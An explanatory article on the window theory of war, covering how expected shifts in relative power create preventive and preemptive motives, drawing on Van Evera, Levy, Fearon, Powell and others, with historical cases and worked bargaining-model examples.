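# The window theory of war: do shifts in power lead states to strike first?

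## What a window is, and what the theory claims

Window theory is an explanation of war from the study of international relations. The idea is that a state that expects to grow weaker relative to a rival has a reason to fight, or risk fighting, before the change is complete. The window is the period when the state's relative strength is about to fall or is already falling. A state "jumps through the window" when it starts a war in that period, or knowingly risks one, because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it soon.

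In a simple example, two neighbouring states dispute a border province. State A has 200 brigades and adds 2 per cent a year, while State B has 150 and adds 10 per cent a year. State B catches up during the fourth year, and after five years it has about 242 brigades to State A's 221. State A's army has grown every year, but in a war between the two, relative power matters, meaning the strength of each state measured against the other. By that measure, State A is the declining state and State B is the rising state.

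Whether the declining state should fight now depends on how likely it thinks a later war is. Suppose the whole province is worth 100 to either side and the declining state holds 60 of it. A war would decide who gets the whole province, and each side would lose the equivalent of 15 by fighting. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning today and a 40 per cent chance in five years, so war is worth 45 to it now and only 25 later. If war were certain to come, it would do best to fight at once. But if war never comes, it keeps its 60. Ignoring what it gains from holding its share in the meantime, waiting is better if it puts the chance of a later war below about 43 per cent.

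A declining state's motive to strike first therefore depends heavily on its forecast of the future. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), the political scientist Jack Levy listed the likelihood of a future war among the factors that determine how strong this motive is, along with the speed of the state's decline and how far behind it expects to end up.

A declining state may also fear the peace that follows a shift in power. Suppose the rival, once stronger, never attacks but demands a new border to match the new balance, which leaves the declining state with 40. War now is worth 45 to the declining state, so it does better by fighting, even though the fighting destroys something both sides could have shared. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a short teaching page, describes this as a choice between a destructive war on good terms today and a less destructive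 peace on bad terms later. The rising state could promise never to demand a new border, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was stronger.

A preventive war is one that a state starts so that it won't have to fight or bargain later from a weaker position. Some writers use the term more narrowly, for wars that a state starts because it expects its rival to attack later. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues for the broader meaning in *Causes of War* (1999). If the government in the example feared only the new border, its war would be preventive under his definition but not under the narrower one.

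Levy placed the motive in leaders' perceptions, which link the shift in power to the outbreak of war. Leaders can therefore start a preventive war over a shift they only imagine, but not over one they haven't noticed.

### Preventive and preemptive war

A preemptive war is one that a state begins because it thinks the other side is about to attack and that moving first brings an advantage. The incentives behind preemptive and preventive wars differ, though people often use the two words interchangeably in everyday speech.

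Moving first can bring a large military advantage. By Van Evera's figures, Israel destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft on the first day of the June 1967 war and lost 19 of its own 197. When a surprise attack can be this effective, both sides are tempted to move first, because each would rather deliver the blow than receive it. A shift in power tempts only the declining state, because the rising state's position improves with each year it puts off the war.

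A first-move advantage and a window can each exist without the other. If the balance of power were frozen and each side would still do better by moving first, there would be a first-move advantage but no window. There would be only a window if neither side gained anything from surprise but one of them would rather fight this year than in five years.

A real crisis can involve both preemptive and preventive motives. Van Evera counts Israel's attack in 1967 as preemptive because Israeli leaders feared an imminent Arab strike and saw a large gain in going first. He also finds a preventive motive, because Arab armies were gathering on Israel's borders and Israeli officers estimated that each day of waiting would add two hundred casualties if war came. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 also relied on surprise, but he does not class it as preemptive because Japan's leaders did not expect the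 United States to strike first in the near future. Their motive was preventive, since they expected Japan to become steadily weaker.

Other scholars, including Dan Reiter, distinguish preemptive from preventive war by timing. On their definition, a preemptive war forestalls an immediate attack and a preventive war forestalls a more distant one. Van Evera objects that this leaves the motive unclear, and that the remedy depends on the motive. Better warning of an attack makes surprise harder, which weakens the case for striking first, but it does not reassure a government that fears its rival will have a much bigger army in five years.

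The theory also faces a difficulty because a window gives only the declining state a reason to fight now. If the rising state wants peace for now as much as the declining state wants war, it should be willing to make concessions to keep the peace, and the two pressures might cancel out. Van Evera answers that shifting power also damages the diplomacy through which the rising state would have to make those concessions, and he develops this answer through seven paths from window to war.

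### The history of the idea

The idea is much older than the term. The Athenian historian Thucydides traced the long war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC to "the growth of Athenian power and the fear that this caused in Sparta". The Roman statesman Cato wanted Rome to destroy a weakened Carthage before it could recover and threaten Rome again. Machiavelli advised rulers to subdue a neighbour while it was weak, since the opportunity would otherwise pass to the neighbour. In 1756 Frederick the Great of Prussia attacked Austria to interrupt its preparations for a war of revenge, and defended the attack on those grounds.

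The best-known warning against preventive war comes from Otto von Bismarck, who led Prussia and then the German Empire between 1862 and 1890. He compared it to committing suicide from fear of death. Yet in Van Evera's account, Bismarck himself went to war with Austria in 1866 partly because Austria had not finished reforming its army, and partly because Prussia could, for a short time, attack without opposition from the other powers.

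Bismarck's remark is about whether preventive war is wise, so it does not refute the theory, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. A state can be tempted into a foolish war, and Bismarck would have had no reason to warn against the temptation if statesmen did not feel it. Van Evera agrees with the warning. He thinks many preventive wars, perhaps most, brought disaster on the states that began them, including the Confederacy in 1861, Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. He counts Japan's war against Russia in 1904 and Israel's war in 1967 among the few that benefited the states that began them.

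Historians had long used "preventive" as a label for wars without turning it into a theory of what causes war. A. J. P. Taylor concluded in 1954 that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and two years later Alfred Vagts published a survey of such wars across several centuries. However, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, most other diplomatic historians gave only a marginal role to the wish to strike before the military balance turned.

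The term "window" for a power shift dates from the 1970s, and writers credit it to James Wade, a US Defense Department official. Scholars took up windows as a possible cause of war in the 1980s. Van Evera names Levy's 1987 article as the first published discussion, but the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow had already raised doubts in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), whose title asks whether states jump through them. In 1999 Van Evera still found the idea controversial and barely developed. His chapter on it is the fullest early attempt to explain how windows would cause war and how to test this.

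### A strong claim and a weak one

Van Evera hypothesizes that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. This hypothesis contains two claims that are easy to confuse.

The strong form of the theory is that windows often cause wars that states would not have started if they had not expected to decline. Van Evera calls windows "a potent cause of war" and argues that nine major wars since 1756 plausibly grew out of the dangers that windows create. The weak form is that a window makes leaders accept more risk. They would still prefer peace, but a war now seems less terrible when they fear a worse one later, so they issue harder threats and let crises run further. Taking more chances in every crisis may eventually lead a government into a war it did not want.

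Van Evera surveyed wars and found preventive motives in most of them. This is not enough to support the strong form, because a survey of wars leaves out every window that closed without one. If declining states faced a hundred windows and went to war in ten, the theory would be a poor guide to what a declining state will do, even if all ten wars had preventive motives. A better test would compare how often war breaks out when windows are large with how often it breaks out when they are small or absent. Van Evera predicts that war is more common when windows are large, but he does not test this because, he says, measuring windows across history would take a massive effort. He tests instead whether leaders in three cases thought and behaved as the theory predicts. Such case studies can show that a window influenced a particular government, but not how often windows do so.

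If fear of decline drives war, the declining state should usually be the one that attacks. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler suggested in *The War Ledger* (1980) that rising states are more likely to attack. To the extent that they are right, this counts against the strong form of the theory.

Most windows may not be real. Van Evera's later lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War* (2018), describe them as "common in perception, rare in reality". He thinks the theory can survive this, because a government that wrongly believes it is about to decline will act as if it were. But counts of troops and factories can't reveal an imaginary window, so researchers have to find out what leaders believed. The evidence of that belief must also date from before the decision for war. Otherwise anyone could defend the theory by assuming that whichever state attacked must have seen a window.

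Leaders' statements also need careful handling. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that the moment was more favourable than it would be in two or three years, which is a clear window argument. Van Evera believes that Hitler relied on such arguments to win over generals who doubted the war. A speech like this is good evidence that the audience found the argument persuasive, but weaker evidence of what moved the speaker. The timing of policy changes and disagreements inside a government are stronger evidence. If the theory is right, a government's policy should harden as its power peaks and soften when it is weak, and the officials who see the larger window should press for the tougher line.

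Evidence of this sort can support the weak form even when no war follows. American defence spending more than tripled between 1950 and 1954, which gave the United States a large but temporary lead over the Soviet Union, and Van Evera describes American policy moving from caution to toughness as the lead grew. President Eisenhower briefly considered preventive war in 1953 but did not start one. Van Evera counts this as a failed prediction, and concludes that a window of moderate size, with no great danger after it closes, can lead a state to risk war without leading it to start one. It would count against the weak form if a government took the same risks when its relative power was lowest as when it was highest, or if officials' views on the coming balance of power did not affect the policies they recommended.

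Van Evera and Levy treat fear of decline as a real cause of war, one that can lead governments to fight when they might otherwise have kept the peace. Sceptics such as Lebow point to the declining states that let their windows close without attacking. If most declining states do this, those that did attack probably had other reasons to fight, and the window affected little more than the timing.

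## Kinds of window: opportunity and vulnerability, long and short

The kind of window a government faces may affect whether it attacks or looks for allies. Van Evera sorts windows by what the declining state stands to lose, how fast the balance of power is shifting, and where the change comes from.

A window of opportunity is a fading chance to gain by attacking, while a window of vulnerability is a growing exposure to attack or coercion by a rival. The Ottoman Empire had a window of opportunity in 1853, when it attacked Russia partly because Britain and France were backing it and might not do so for long. Japan's window in 1904 was mainly one of vulnerability, because Russia's forces in the Far East were growing daily.

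A single window can involve both opportunity and vulnerability if a state could conquer its rival today but expects to be at the rival's mercy later. The state can gain by attacking now and has reason to fear waiting. Japan was close to this position in 1941. The war in Europe had left the Dutch and French colonies in Asia unprotected, while an American oil embargo would leave Japan's navy without fuel within two years.

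Long-term windows come from slow trends, such as different rates of economic growth or military build-up. Short-term windows come from actions that change the balance quickly, such as mobilising an army or moving it to the front. Germany had both kinds against Russia in 1914. A short-term window can also come from a rival's temporary weakness. In 1755 France sent troops to North America in warships stripped of their guns, and Britain seized the chance to attack the nearly defenceless fleet.

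Internal windows come from economic or military changes inside the states. External windows come from diplomacy, for example when a state briefly has more allies than usual. The United States went to war with Britain in 1812 partly because Napoleon was tying down British forces in Europe. Israel had both kinds of window when it attacked Egypt in 1956. Egypt had bought a large quantity of Czech arms the year before, and Israel had a rare chance to fight beside Britain and France.

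### A window that changes sides

Suppose that Northland and Southland are rivals, and that either state needs one and a half times as many brigades as the other to conquer it. Southland rearms first. Northland has the larger economy but responds late. Both governments foresee the figures below, and after year 10 the balance stops changing.

| Year | Northland's brigades | Southland's brigades | Stronger side | Who has a window |
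|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 | Northland, 1.50 to 1 | Northland: opportunity and vulnerability |
| 2 | 90 | 95 | Southland, 1.06 to 1 | Northland: vulnerability |
| 4 | 100 | 150 | Southland, 1.50 to 1 | Southland: opportunity and vulnerability |
| 6 | 150 | 170 | Southland, 1.13 to 1 | Southland: vulnerability |
| 8 | 210 | 170 | Northland, 1.24 to 1 | Southland: vulnerability |
| 10 | 255 | 170 | Northland, 1.50 to 1 | Neither |

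In year 0 Northland can conquer Southland, but it will soon lose that ability, and in year 4 Southland will be able to conquer Northland. By year 2 Northland's opportunity has gone. It is still getting weaker relative to Southland, but an attack would probably end in stalemate, so it has more reason to look for allies or buy arms than to start a war.

In year 4, the window shifts to Southland. Its army keeps growing for a while, but Northland's grows faster, so Southland is now the declining state. It can conquer Northland this year, but by year 10 it will be vulnerable to conquest itself.

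In year 10 Northland is strong enough to attack again, but neither state has a window. Northland could conquer Southland just as easily in year 15, so if it attacks now, it must have some other reason for its timing.

### How strong the motive is

Two states can both have windows of vulnerability and feel very different pressure to fight. In *Preventive War: Concept and Propositions*, Levy therefore treats prevention as a motive that varies in strength, and as a strategy a government can choose, rather than as a type of war. He objects that the label "preventive war" confuses a cause with its effect. He can think of no war that would qualify if the motive had to be sufficient to cause it. If the motive only had to be necessary, people could overlook other conditions that were just as necessary, as he thinks happens with Israel's war in 1956. He keeps the term for wars in which the preventive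 motive was the main cause.

A. J. P. Taylor's verdict on the wars of 1848 to 1918 is therefore less striking than it sounds, because preventive motives could have been present in all of those wars but decisive in only a few.

Levy expects the motive for preventive war to be stronger when a state thinks its decline will be permanent, and weaker when it could find allies, buy arms or revive its economy instead of fighting. He also separates gradual shifts in power from sudden steps. In 1904 Japan saw Russia enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, but it also expected a jump in Russian strength once the Trans-Siberian Railway was complete. Such a step is hard to classify as a long-term or short-term window. Japan had plenty of warning because the railway took years to build, but much of its loss of relative power would come at once, which gave it something close to a deadline.

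The political scientist Dale Copeland tried to combine such ideas into one theory in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He begins by noting that decline is common but major war is rare, which is a problem for any simple version of window theory. He argues that a great power is most likely to start a major war when it is still militarily strong but expects a deep and inevitable decline. A shallow decline would leave it able to defend itself, and if arms or reforms could stop the decline, they would usually do it less harm than a war. A state that had already fallen far behind would probably lose.

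These conditions conflict. A state has its best chance of winning at the peak of its strength, when its decline has barely begun and forecasts of further decline are least certain. If it waits for proof that it is declining, it will have to fight at worse odds.

Copeland also looks at responses short of war. *パワー・シフト理論* ("Power Shift Theory"), a chapter of a Japanese thesis, describes his scale of options, which runs from reassuring the rival, through doing nothing, deterring it and provoking a crisis, to starting a war. A study that recorded only war or peace would miss a declining state that provoked a dangerous crisis but went no further.

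Levy, drawing on Copeland, argues that a shift in power is more dangerous when there are only two great powers. When there are several, the declining state is more likely to find allies. It also has more to fear from a war that weakens both it and its rival, because a third power could take advantage.

Copeland's condition that the attacker must still be strong has exceptions. *Posing Problems without Catching Up*, by the political scientist Thomas Christensen (2001), discusses several reasons why weaker states attack stronger ones. It cites an estimate that Japan had less than a tenth of America's war potential in 1937, and a study by John Arquilla suggesting that the state that starts a great-power war usually loses it. Levy accepts Japan in 1941 as an important exception to the rule that weak states rarely choose preventive war against stronger rivals whose lead is growing. Copeland's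 condition may be a better guide to when a preventive war makes military sense than to which states will start one.

### Trends and China's use of force

Christensen has also studied how Chinese leaders' reading of long-term trends affects their decisions to use force. In an article for the Hoover Institution, he argues that China does not need military superiority before it fights, because its aim is to coerce an enemy and alter a trend rather than to dominate. *What Will Drive China to War?* reports that most scholars reach a similar conclusion, and describes China as attacking when it worries that its enemies are closing in rather than when it feels confident about the future.

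The expected trend can change much faster than the balance of forces. In the first half of 2000, Christensen found little optimism in Beijing about long-term peace with Taiwan. By January 2001, Taiwan's new president faced economic difficulties and low approval ratings, and Chinese elites seemed more confident of an eventual settlement on their terms. The two sides' armed forces can't have changed much in those months, but Beijing now expected to lose less by waiting. Christensen does not name the people he interviewed for this evidence, so other researchers can't easily check it.

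This example stretches the idea of a window. China feared that Taiwan would drift towards independence, which is different from fearing its own decline in strength. Levy limits the term "preventive war" to military responses to shifts in military power. He thinks that extending it to threats to a state's prestige or to the international order would lump together too many different causes.

In *Power Shifts and Escalation*, the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel (2008) looks for decline within particular disputes, and contrasts this approach with Christensen's *Windows and War*, which concentrates on China's overall position in the world. Fravel argues that a state's bargaining power in a territorial dispute depends on how much of the land it holds and how well it can use military force across the whole area. China had used force in 6 of its 23 disputes since 1949, usually when a rival was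 occupying more of the land or improving its local military position. It had offered concessions in 17, and it had not become more aggressive over territory as its economy and armed forces grew after 1990.

Fravel's comparison includes disputes that stayed peaceful, so it avoids the main fault of surveys of wars alone. It also shows that a state can be rising in the world while declining in a particular dispute. But it covers only six uses of force, and Fravel counts troop deployments, road-building and elections on disputed land as possible signs of decline. Rivals often do such things, so a researcher who looks for a decline before an attack has a good chance of finding one.

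### Korea in 1950

Van Evera treats China's attack on American forces in Korea in November 1950 as a case of first-move advantage rather than window-jumping, and the order of events largely supports him. The attack can look like window-jumping because a much weaker state struck a stronger one that was advancing towards its border.

The United States did have a short-term window of opportunity that autumn. North Korea had invaded the South in June, and its army fell apart after American forces landed at Inchon in September. American forces could destroy it only if they pursued it before it regrouped. *The United States and the Causes of War* (Ellis 2026) describes how the success at Inchon led President Truman to adopt a new aim, unifying Korea under one government.

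Mao decided to intervene in the first half of October. According to Van Evera, he first planned to hold a defensive line in central North Korea, build up his forces and attack in perhaps six months. But General Douglas MacArthur's troops advanced so quickly that they overran the positions Mao had meant to defend. They were also moving north in two groups separated by mountains, which left them open to a surprise attack.

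Mao switched to luring American forces forward. China had directly warned the United States on 3 October not to enter the North, but after the middle of the month it fell almost silent. Its troops fought briefly, disappeared, and later released 27 wounded prisoners to suggest that they were short of supplies and retreating. In mid-November MacArthur believed that China had at most 70,000 soldiers in Korea, when it had at least 260,000. The main attack came on 26 November.

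Window theory does not explain this deception. It predicts that a rising state will hide its strength and its grievances because it wants to put off the war. Van Evera points out that the American position was improving as the troops neared the Chinese border, so by this logic the United States should have been lulling China. China's reason to hide its strength was to keep the advantage of surprise. Mao's original plan also counts against a short-term window, since a government that expected to weaken within weeks is unlikely to have planned to wait six months.

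China's decision to enter the war at all is harder to classify. Christensen argues that its leaders had convinced themselves that war was inevitable, and that a bold attack might drive the Americans off the peninsula and improve China's long-term prospects. In his later lecture notes, Van Evera attributes the attack to fear of an American invasion of Manchuria, the Chinese region next to Korea. Fear of a worse position later may therefore explain why China fought, while the first-move advantage explains how and when it struck.

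### Rising states that attack

North Korea's invasion in June 1950 raises another difficulty: a state may attack simply because it is now strong enough. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, describes how Truman and his military chiefs wanted to withdraw about 50,000 troops from Korea as quickly as possible. In a speech in January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson also left Korea outside the American "defensive perimeter". China approved the invasion because it expected the United States to stay out. North Korea clearly saw an opportunity, but it had a window only if its leaders expected that opportunity to pass, for instance because the South was about to build a better army.

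*パワー・シフト理論* makes such attacks a second branch of the theory, called "opportunistic war". It assigns the window of opportunity to the rising state, whereas Van Evera's typology assigns it to the declining state, whose chance is fading. The thesis criticises Van Evera for assuming that rising states prefer to wait. While it waits, a state has to do without whatever it hopes to win. If conquest would leave a state 20 better off this year and 25 next year, it should wait unless having the prize a year earlier is worth more than 5.

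Rising states can have good reasons to attack, but the shift in power still gives them a reason to delay. Opportunistic attacks should be more likely once a state's rise has levelled off, as Northland's has by year 10, or when the prize is valuable and the war looks likely to bring few losses. Van Evera allows for opportunistic wars but attributes them to first-move advantages and easy conquest. He also cites the political scientist Robert Gilpin's view that rising states become more aggressive because they think their new power entitles them to higher status. Fravel's evidence on China's territorial disputes goes against that view, since China usually used force after its position had declined.

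### Decline followed by recovery

A state that expects to fall behind and then recover has less reason to fight, because it only has to get through a few bad years. Levy considers this the critical factor in Britain's appeasement of Germany in the mid-1930s, when British leaders expected Germany's gain in relative power to be temporary.

However, the rival may foresee the recovery too. In the example, Southland will know in year 4 that its advantage won't last, so it may attack then, and Northland can work this out in year 0. Van Evera argues that a declining state may fear such a preventive attack when it expects the trend to reverse later. The expected recovery therefore makes waiting safer for Northland only if allies or strong defences can protect it around year 4.

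### Which distinctions change the prediction

The difference between opportunity and vulnerability affects what might prevent a war. If a vulnerable state could trust its rival's promise of restraint, it would lose much of its reason to attack. The same promise would do little to stop a state that just wanted to take territory while it could.

Vulnerability may also be a stronger motive than opportunity. Levy cites psychological evidence that people tend to accept more risk when they face losses, and that they discount future losses less than future gains. But he notes that leaders' attitudes to risk are hard to measure even in a single historical case.

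The length of a window affects how a government can respond. With ten years' warning, it can rearm, look for allies or negotiate, but with three weeks it can do little except attack, back down or accept a hurried bargain. Whether the decline is permanent may matter just as much, although Van Evera's typology has no separate category for it. The measure of power matters too, because if Fravel is right, an observer who tracked only China's total strength would have missed the local declines that led it to fight.

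Internal and external windows differ mostly in the source of the change. A government has the same reason to hurry whether its rival is training new divisions or gaining a new ally. The source matters mainly because it helps predict how long the change will last, since an alliance can collapse in a week and a gap in economic growth may persist for decades.

Real and imagined windows tempt leaders in the same way but need different remedies. Better information could prevent a war over an imagined decline, but if the decline is real, the information might only confirm the government's fears.

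## Why a bargain may fail when power is shifting

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so a rising state should be able to avoid war by offering its declining rival more than the rival could get by fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), treats the failure to reach such a deal as the central puzzle about war. He considers the usual account of preventive war incomplete, because it explains why the declining state might want to fight but not why the rising state doesn't offer it a better deal.

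In Fearon's example, two players have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Political scientists call this set of deals the bargaining range. Here it is $40 wide, the amount the two players together save by not fighting.

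Even a state that is certain to lose a war has some bargaining power. Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) point out that the loser can still inflict losses on the winner, so the winner does better by leaving it something than by fighting. They also show that two states can't both be unhappy enough with a border to fight over it. If one is, the other would rather move the border than go to war. On this reasoning, borders should follow the balance of power without fighting.

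Fearon doubts that many wars happen because the prize, such as a throne, cannot be divided, since states can usually add money or other issues to the deal. Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even then, two states could avoid fighting by holding a lottery for the throne with the same odds as a war. The difficulty would be getting the loser to honour the result.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might fail to reach a bargain. One is that they have private information and a motive to mislead each other. In 1904 Japan could not prove its military strength to Russia by announcing it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. The other is a commitment problem, in which a state can't bind itself to keep its side of a bargain. In preventive war, the rising state can't bind itself not to use its future strength.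 This can cause a war even if neither side has private information.

### Fearon's condition for preventive war

In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. Each period, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on.

The result depends on four numbers:

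- p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now.
- p₂ is its chance of winning from the next period onwards.
- δ is the weight that both states put on the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a prize of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today, and the endless series of prizes is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.
- c is what a war would cost the declining state, in the same units. If c is 2, the war costs it as much as losing the whole prize for two periods.

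Whether the declining state fights now depends partly on what it can expect after the shift. A war at that point would be worth (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c to the declining state. The rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking that war, so the declining state will get only what the war would be worth to it.

The rising state can try to make up for this by being generous today, but the most it can hand over in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c] to the declining state, while war now is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c. The declining state fights if war now is worth more. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling gives Fearon's condition:

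δ·p₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)²·c

Suppose δ is 0.9, p₁ is 0.5 and c is 2. The right-hand side is then 0.02. The declining state therefore fights if p₂ is above 0.52/0.9, or about 0.58, which is a rise of about eight percentage points in the rival's chance of winning.

| Rising state's later chance of winning | Share it will demand later | Most that peace can be worth to the declining state | Value of war now |
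|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 3.70 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 75% | 3.25 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 2.80 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 1.90 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 100% | 1.00 | 3 |

The war is wasteful for both states. If the rising state would also lose 2 by fighting, war now is worth 3 to each of them, while a permanent even split would be worth 5 to each. Both governments can work this out, but no court or police force can hold the rising state to the even split. If p₂ is 0.6, the rising state will be able to take 80 per cent of the prize next period, because its rival will do no better by fighting than by accepting the other 20 per cent.

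The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. Fearon notes that if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting a larger demand, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to fight now. But the threat isn't believable, because after the shift the state would gain nothing by carrying it out.

Neither state in the model misjudges the other's strength or motives, so reassurance about intentions would not prevent the war. A rising state with modest aims will still take more when it can do so without giving anything up. The declining state may also go to war without fearing an attack. Fearon's example is the American war against Iraq over Kuwait in 1991. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, though it would not have invaded. *Will competition over advanced AI lead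 to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI.

The condition also depends on how much governments care about the future, and in this model only far-sighted governments fight preventive wars. If δ were 0.5 in the example, the declining state would never fight, because δ·p₂ could not exceed 0.5 even if its rival became certain to win.

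### When war costs too much

In Fearon's model, the rising state can't demand more than the whole prize. His inequality leaves out this limit, so it seems to imply that a large enough shift can justify a very costly war. With c at 8, for example, the inequality puts the threshold for p₂ at about 0.64.

If the declining state takes the whole prize in the first period and concedes everything afterward, it gets a total of 1. War now is worth 5 − c, which is less than 1 if c is greater than 4. In that case, no shift in power can make war the better choice, even one that makes the rival certain to win next period.

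A state might still fight at such a cost if it expected something worse than losing the prize, such as mass killing or the destruction of its political system. With c at 8, war now is worth −3. If the declining state instead gets the whole prize for one period and then suffers a loss of L, its payoff is 1 − 0.9L, so war is better only if L is more than about 4.4. This loss would be in addition to losing the prize, and nearly half as large as the value of holding the whole prize for ever.

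The loss would also have to be one that the declining state couldn't avoid by fighting later. A war next period would be worth 10(1 − p₂) − 8, which is below −4.4 only if p₂ is above about 0.64. This is the same threshold as in Fearon's inequality, so the inequality does hold for very costly wars if the declining state has a large enough loss to fear.

Anyone arguing for an extremely costly preventive war therefore has to do more than forecast that the rival will be stronger. They also have to explain what the rival would do to a state that had already given up everything in dispute, and why. A rival that could get whatever it wanted by threats would have little reason to attack.

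In Fearon's formulation, c is the cost of war relative to the value of what the states are fighting over. A very destructive war can therefore have a low c if the prize is valuable enough, and a war expected to do little damage can have a high c if the states have little to gain from winning. Casualty estimates alone can't show which side of the limit a dispute falls on.

### Large and rapid shifts

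In Powell's more general version of the problem, two parties have to divide a series of benefits, and neither can commit to future divisions. Each can use force to secure a share, but force destroys some of the benefits, and the share each could secure changes over time. Powell finds this structure in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states.

Bargaining can break down if power shifts far enough and fast enough. Powell compares the size of the shift from one period to the next with the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side could get by fighting. If the shift is larger than the surplus, the side gaining power can't promise enough to keep the peace.

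Powell's condition for war is much harder to meet than Fearon's on the same numbers. In the example, with a war costing each side 2, fighting now is worth 3 to each state out of a total of 10, which leaves a surplus of 4. Fearon assumes the rising state makes every demand, so it captures the whole surplus later. Powell asks what the rising state could credibly promise. If p₂, its chance of winning a later war, is 0.6, that war would be worth 4 to it, so it could accept a deal that left as much as 6 for its rival. Under Powell's condition, war becomes unavoidable only when p₂ exceeds about 0.98.

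The low threshold of 0.58 therefore holds only if the rising state can press its full advantage. Between 0.58 and 0.98, peace depends on how much of the surplus the declining state can keep, which may depend on its negotiating skill or on whether its rival needs its cooperation on other matters. The same shift in power could lead one pair of states to fight but not another.

Powell argues that the same mechanism explains preemptive war. When striking first brings an advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which in effect shifts power towards the rival.

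Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon argues that Finland refused largely because it expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. Both countries wanted to avoid the war that followed.

This danger arises only when taking territory causes a jump in power, as when one side gains control of a mountain pass. Fearon later showed that if each small piece of territory changes the balance only slightly, the stronger side can take one piece after another and the weaker side will never find it worth fighting. Powell calculates how large the jump must be to make war certain when war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If war destroys a fifth, control of the pass must raise the stronger side's chance of winning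 by at least 25 percentage points, which few passes would do.

A rising state can also try to make the shift smaller. Fearon notes that it may have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one great power gained territory, the others expected gains of their own, which reduced their incentive for preventive war. This works only if a state can hand over the source of its strength, and a growing population or a better education system is much harder to share than a province.

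### Slow shifts

Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) analyses shifts that last for any number of periods, and shows that a relatively slow shift can cause war if it continues for long enough. Powell's condition covers only one period ahead, so it can wrongly suggest that gradual change is safe. Under that condition, a rising state that gains only a little strength each year can offset each gain with a small concession.

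Small changes can add up. Suppose that δ is 0.99, so the endless series of prizes is worth 100 today, and that war would cost each side 5. The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now and gains two percentage points a year for ten years.

The declining state can get 65 by fighting today. In a year, war will be worth 27 to the rising state, so the two claims add up to about 92 in today's terms. That is less than 100, so the states can get through the year peacefully. But in ten years, war will be worth 45 to the rising state, or about 41 in today's terms, which brings the two claims to about 106. No series of peaceful concessions can satisfy both states, even though no single year's change is large enough to cause a war.

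The result depends on patience as well as persistence. If δ were 0.9, the claim of 45 in ten years would be worth only about 16 today, and the problem would disappear.

Krainin also finds that a shift may cause war only after a delay. If a rival is building a fortress that will be finished in five years, the declining state can collect concessions for four years and attack just before the fortress is ready. A researcher who looked for war only at the start of the decline would miss this war. But allowing for a delay of any length would make the theory very hard to refute, because almost any war between two rivals follows some change in their relative power.

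These results connect the bargaining models to power transition theory, the tradition of Organski and Kugler, which focuses on changes in national strength over decades. They do not show whether long, slow shifts usually lead to war, and Krainin's condition applies when states can foresee the whole path of the shift.

### Shifts that a state chooses

Fearon, Powell and Krainin treat the shift in power as something that happens to the two states. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), object that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post about their work on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, compares two American allies, Japan and West Germany, with Iran. The allies' economies grew rapidly relative to America's in the 1980s, but both countries chose not to build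 powerful armed forces or nuclear weapons, and the United States never saw them as security threats. Iran was not catching up economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position by protecting it from an American invasion.

Debs and Monteiro argue that peace prevails if the rival can see such an investment being made. The investing state knows that its rival would launch a preventive war before the new weapons were ready, so it doesn't start building them, and power doesn't shift.

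The danger comes from investments that the rival might not detect. Suppose a state would gain 3 if a secret weapons programme succeeded, and lose 4 if the rival discovered it and attacked. The programme is worth the risk if the chance of discovery is below three in seven, or about 43 per cent. The rival knows this, so it can't be reassured by finding nothing.

The rival may then attack on suspicion. If the finished weapon would do it 10 units of harm and a preventive war would do it 4, it does better by attacking whenever it thinks the chance that a programme exists is above 40 per cent, so it could easily attack a state that has no programme. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

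In Fearon's model, better information can't prevent war, because both states already know everything that matters. But when a state can choose whether to cause the shift in power, inspections can prevent war by making a secret programme too risky to attempt, and by letting an innocent state prove that it has none. Inspections work only if the state believes that its rival can and would attack a programme they revealed, since otherwise it can build one openly.

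The argument applies less well to economic growth. It is hard to deter a government from building a productive economy, and growth brings benefits that the government would want even without military ambitions. The earlier models still apply better to shifts in power that come from growth.

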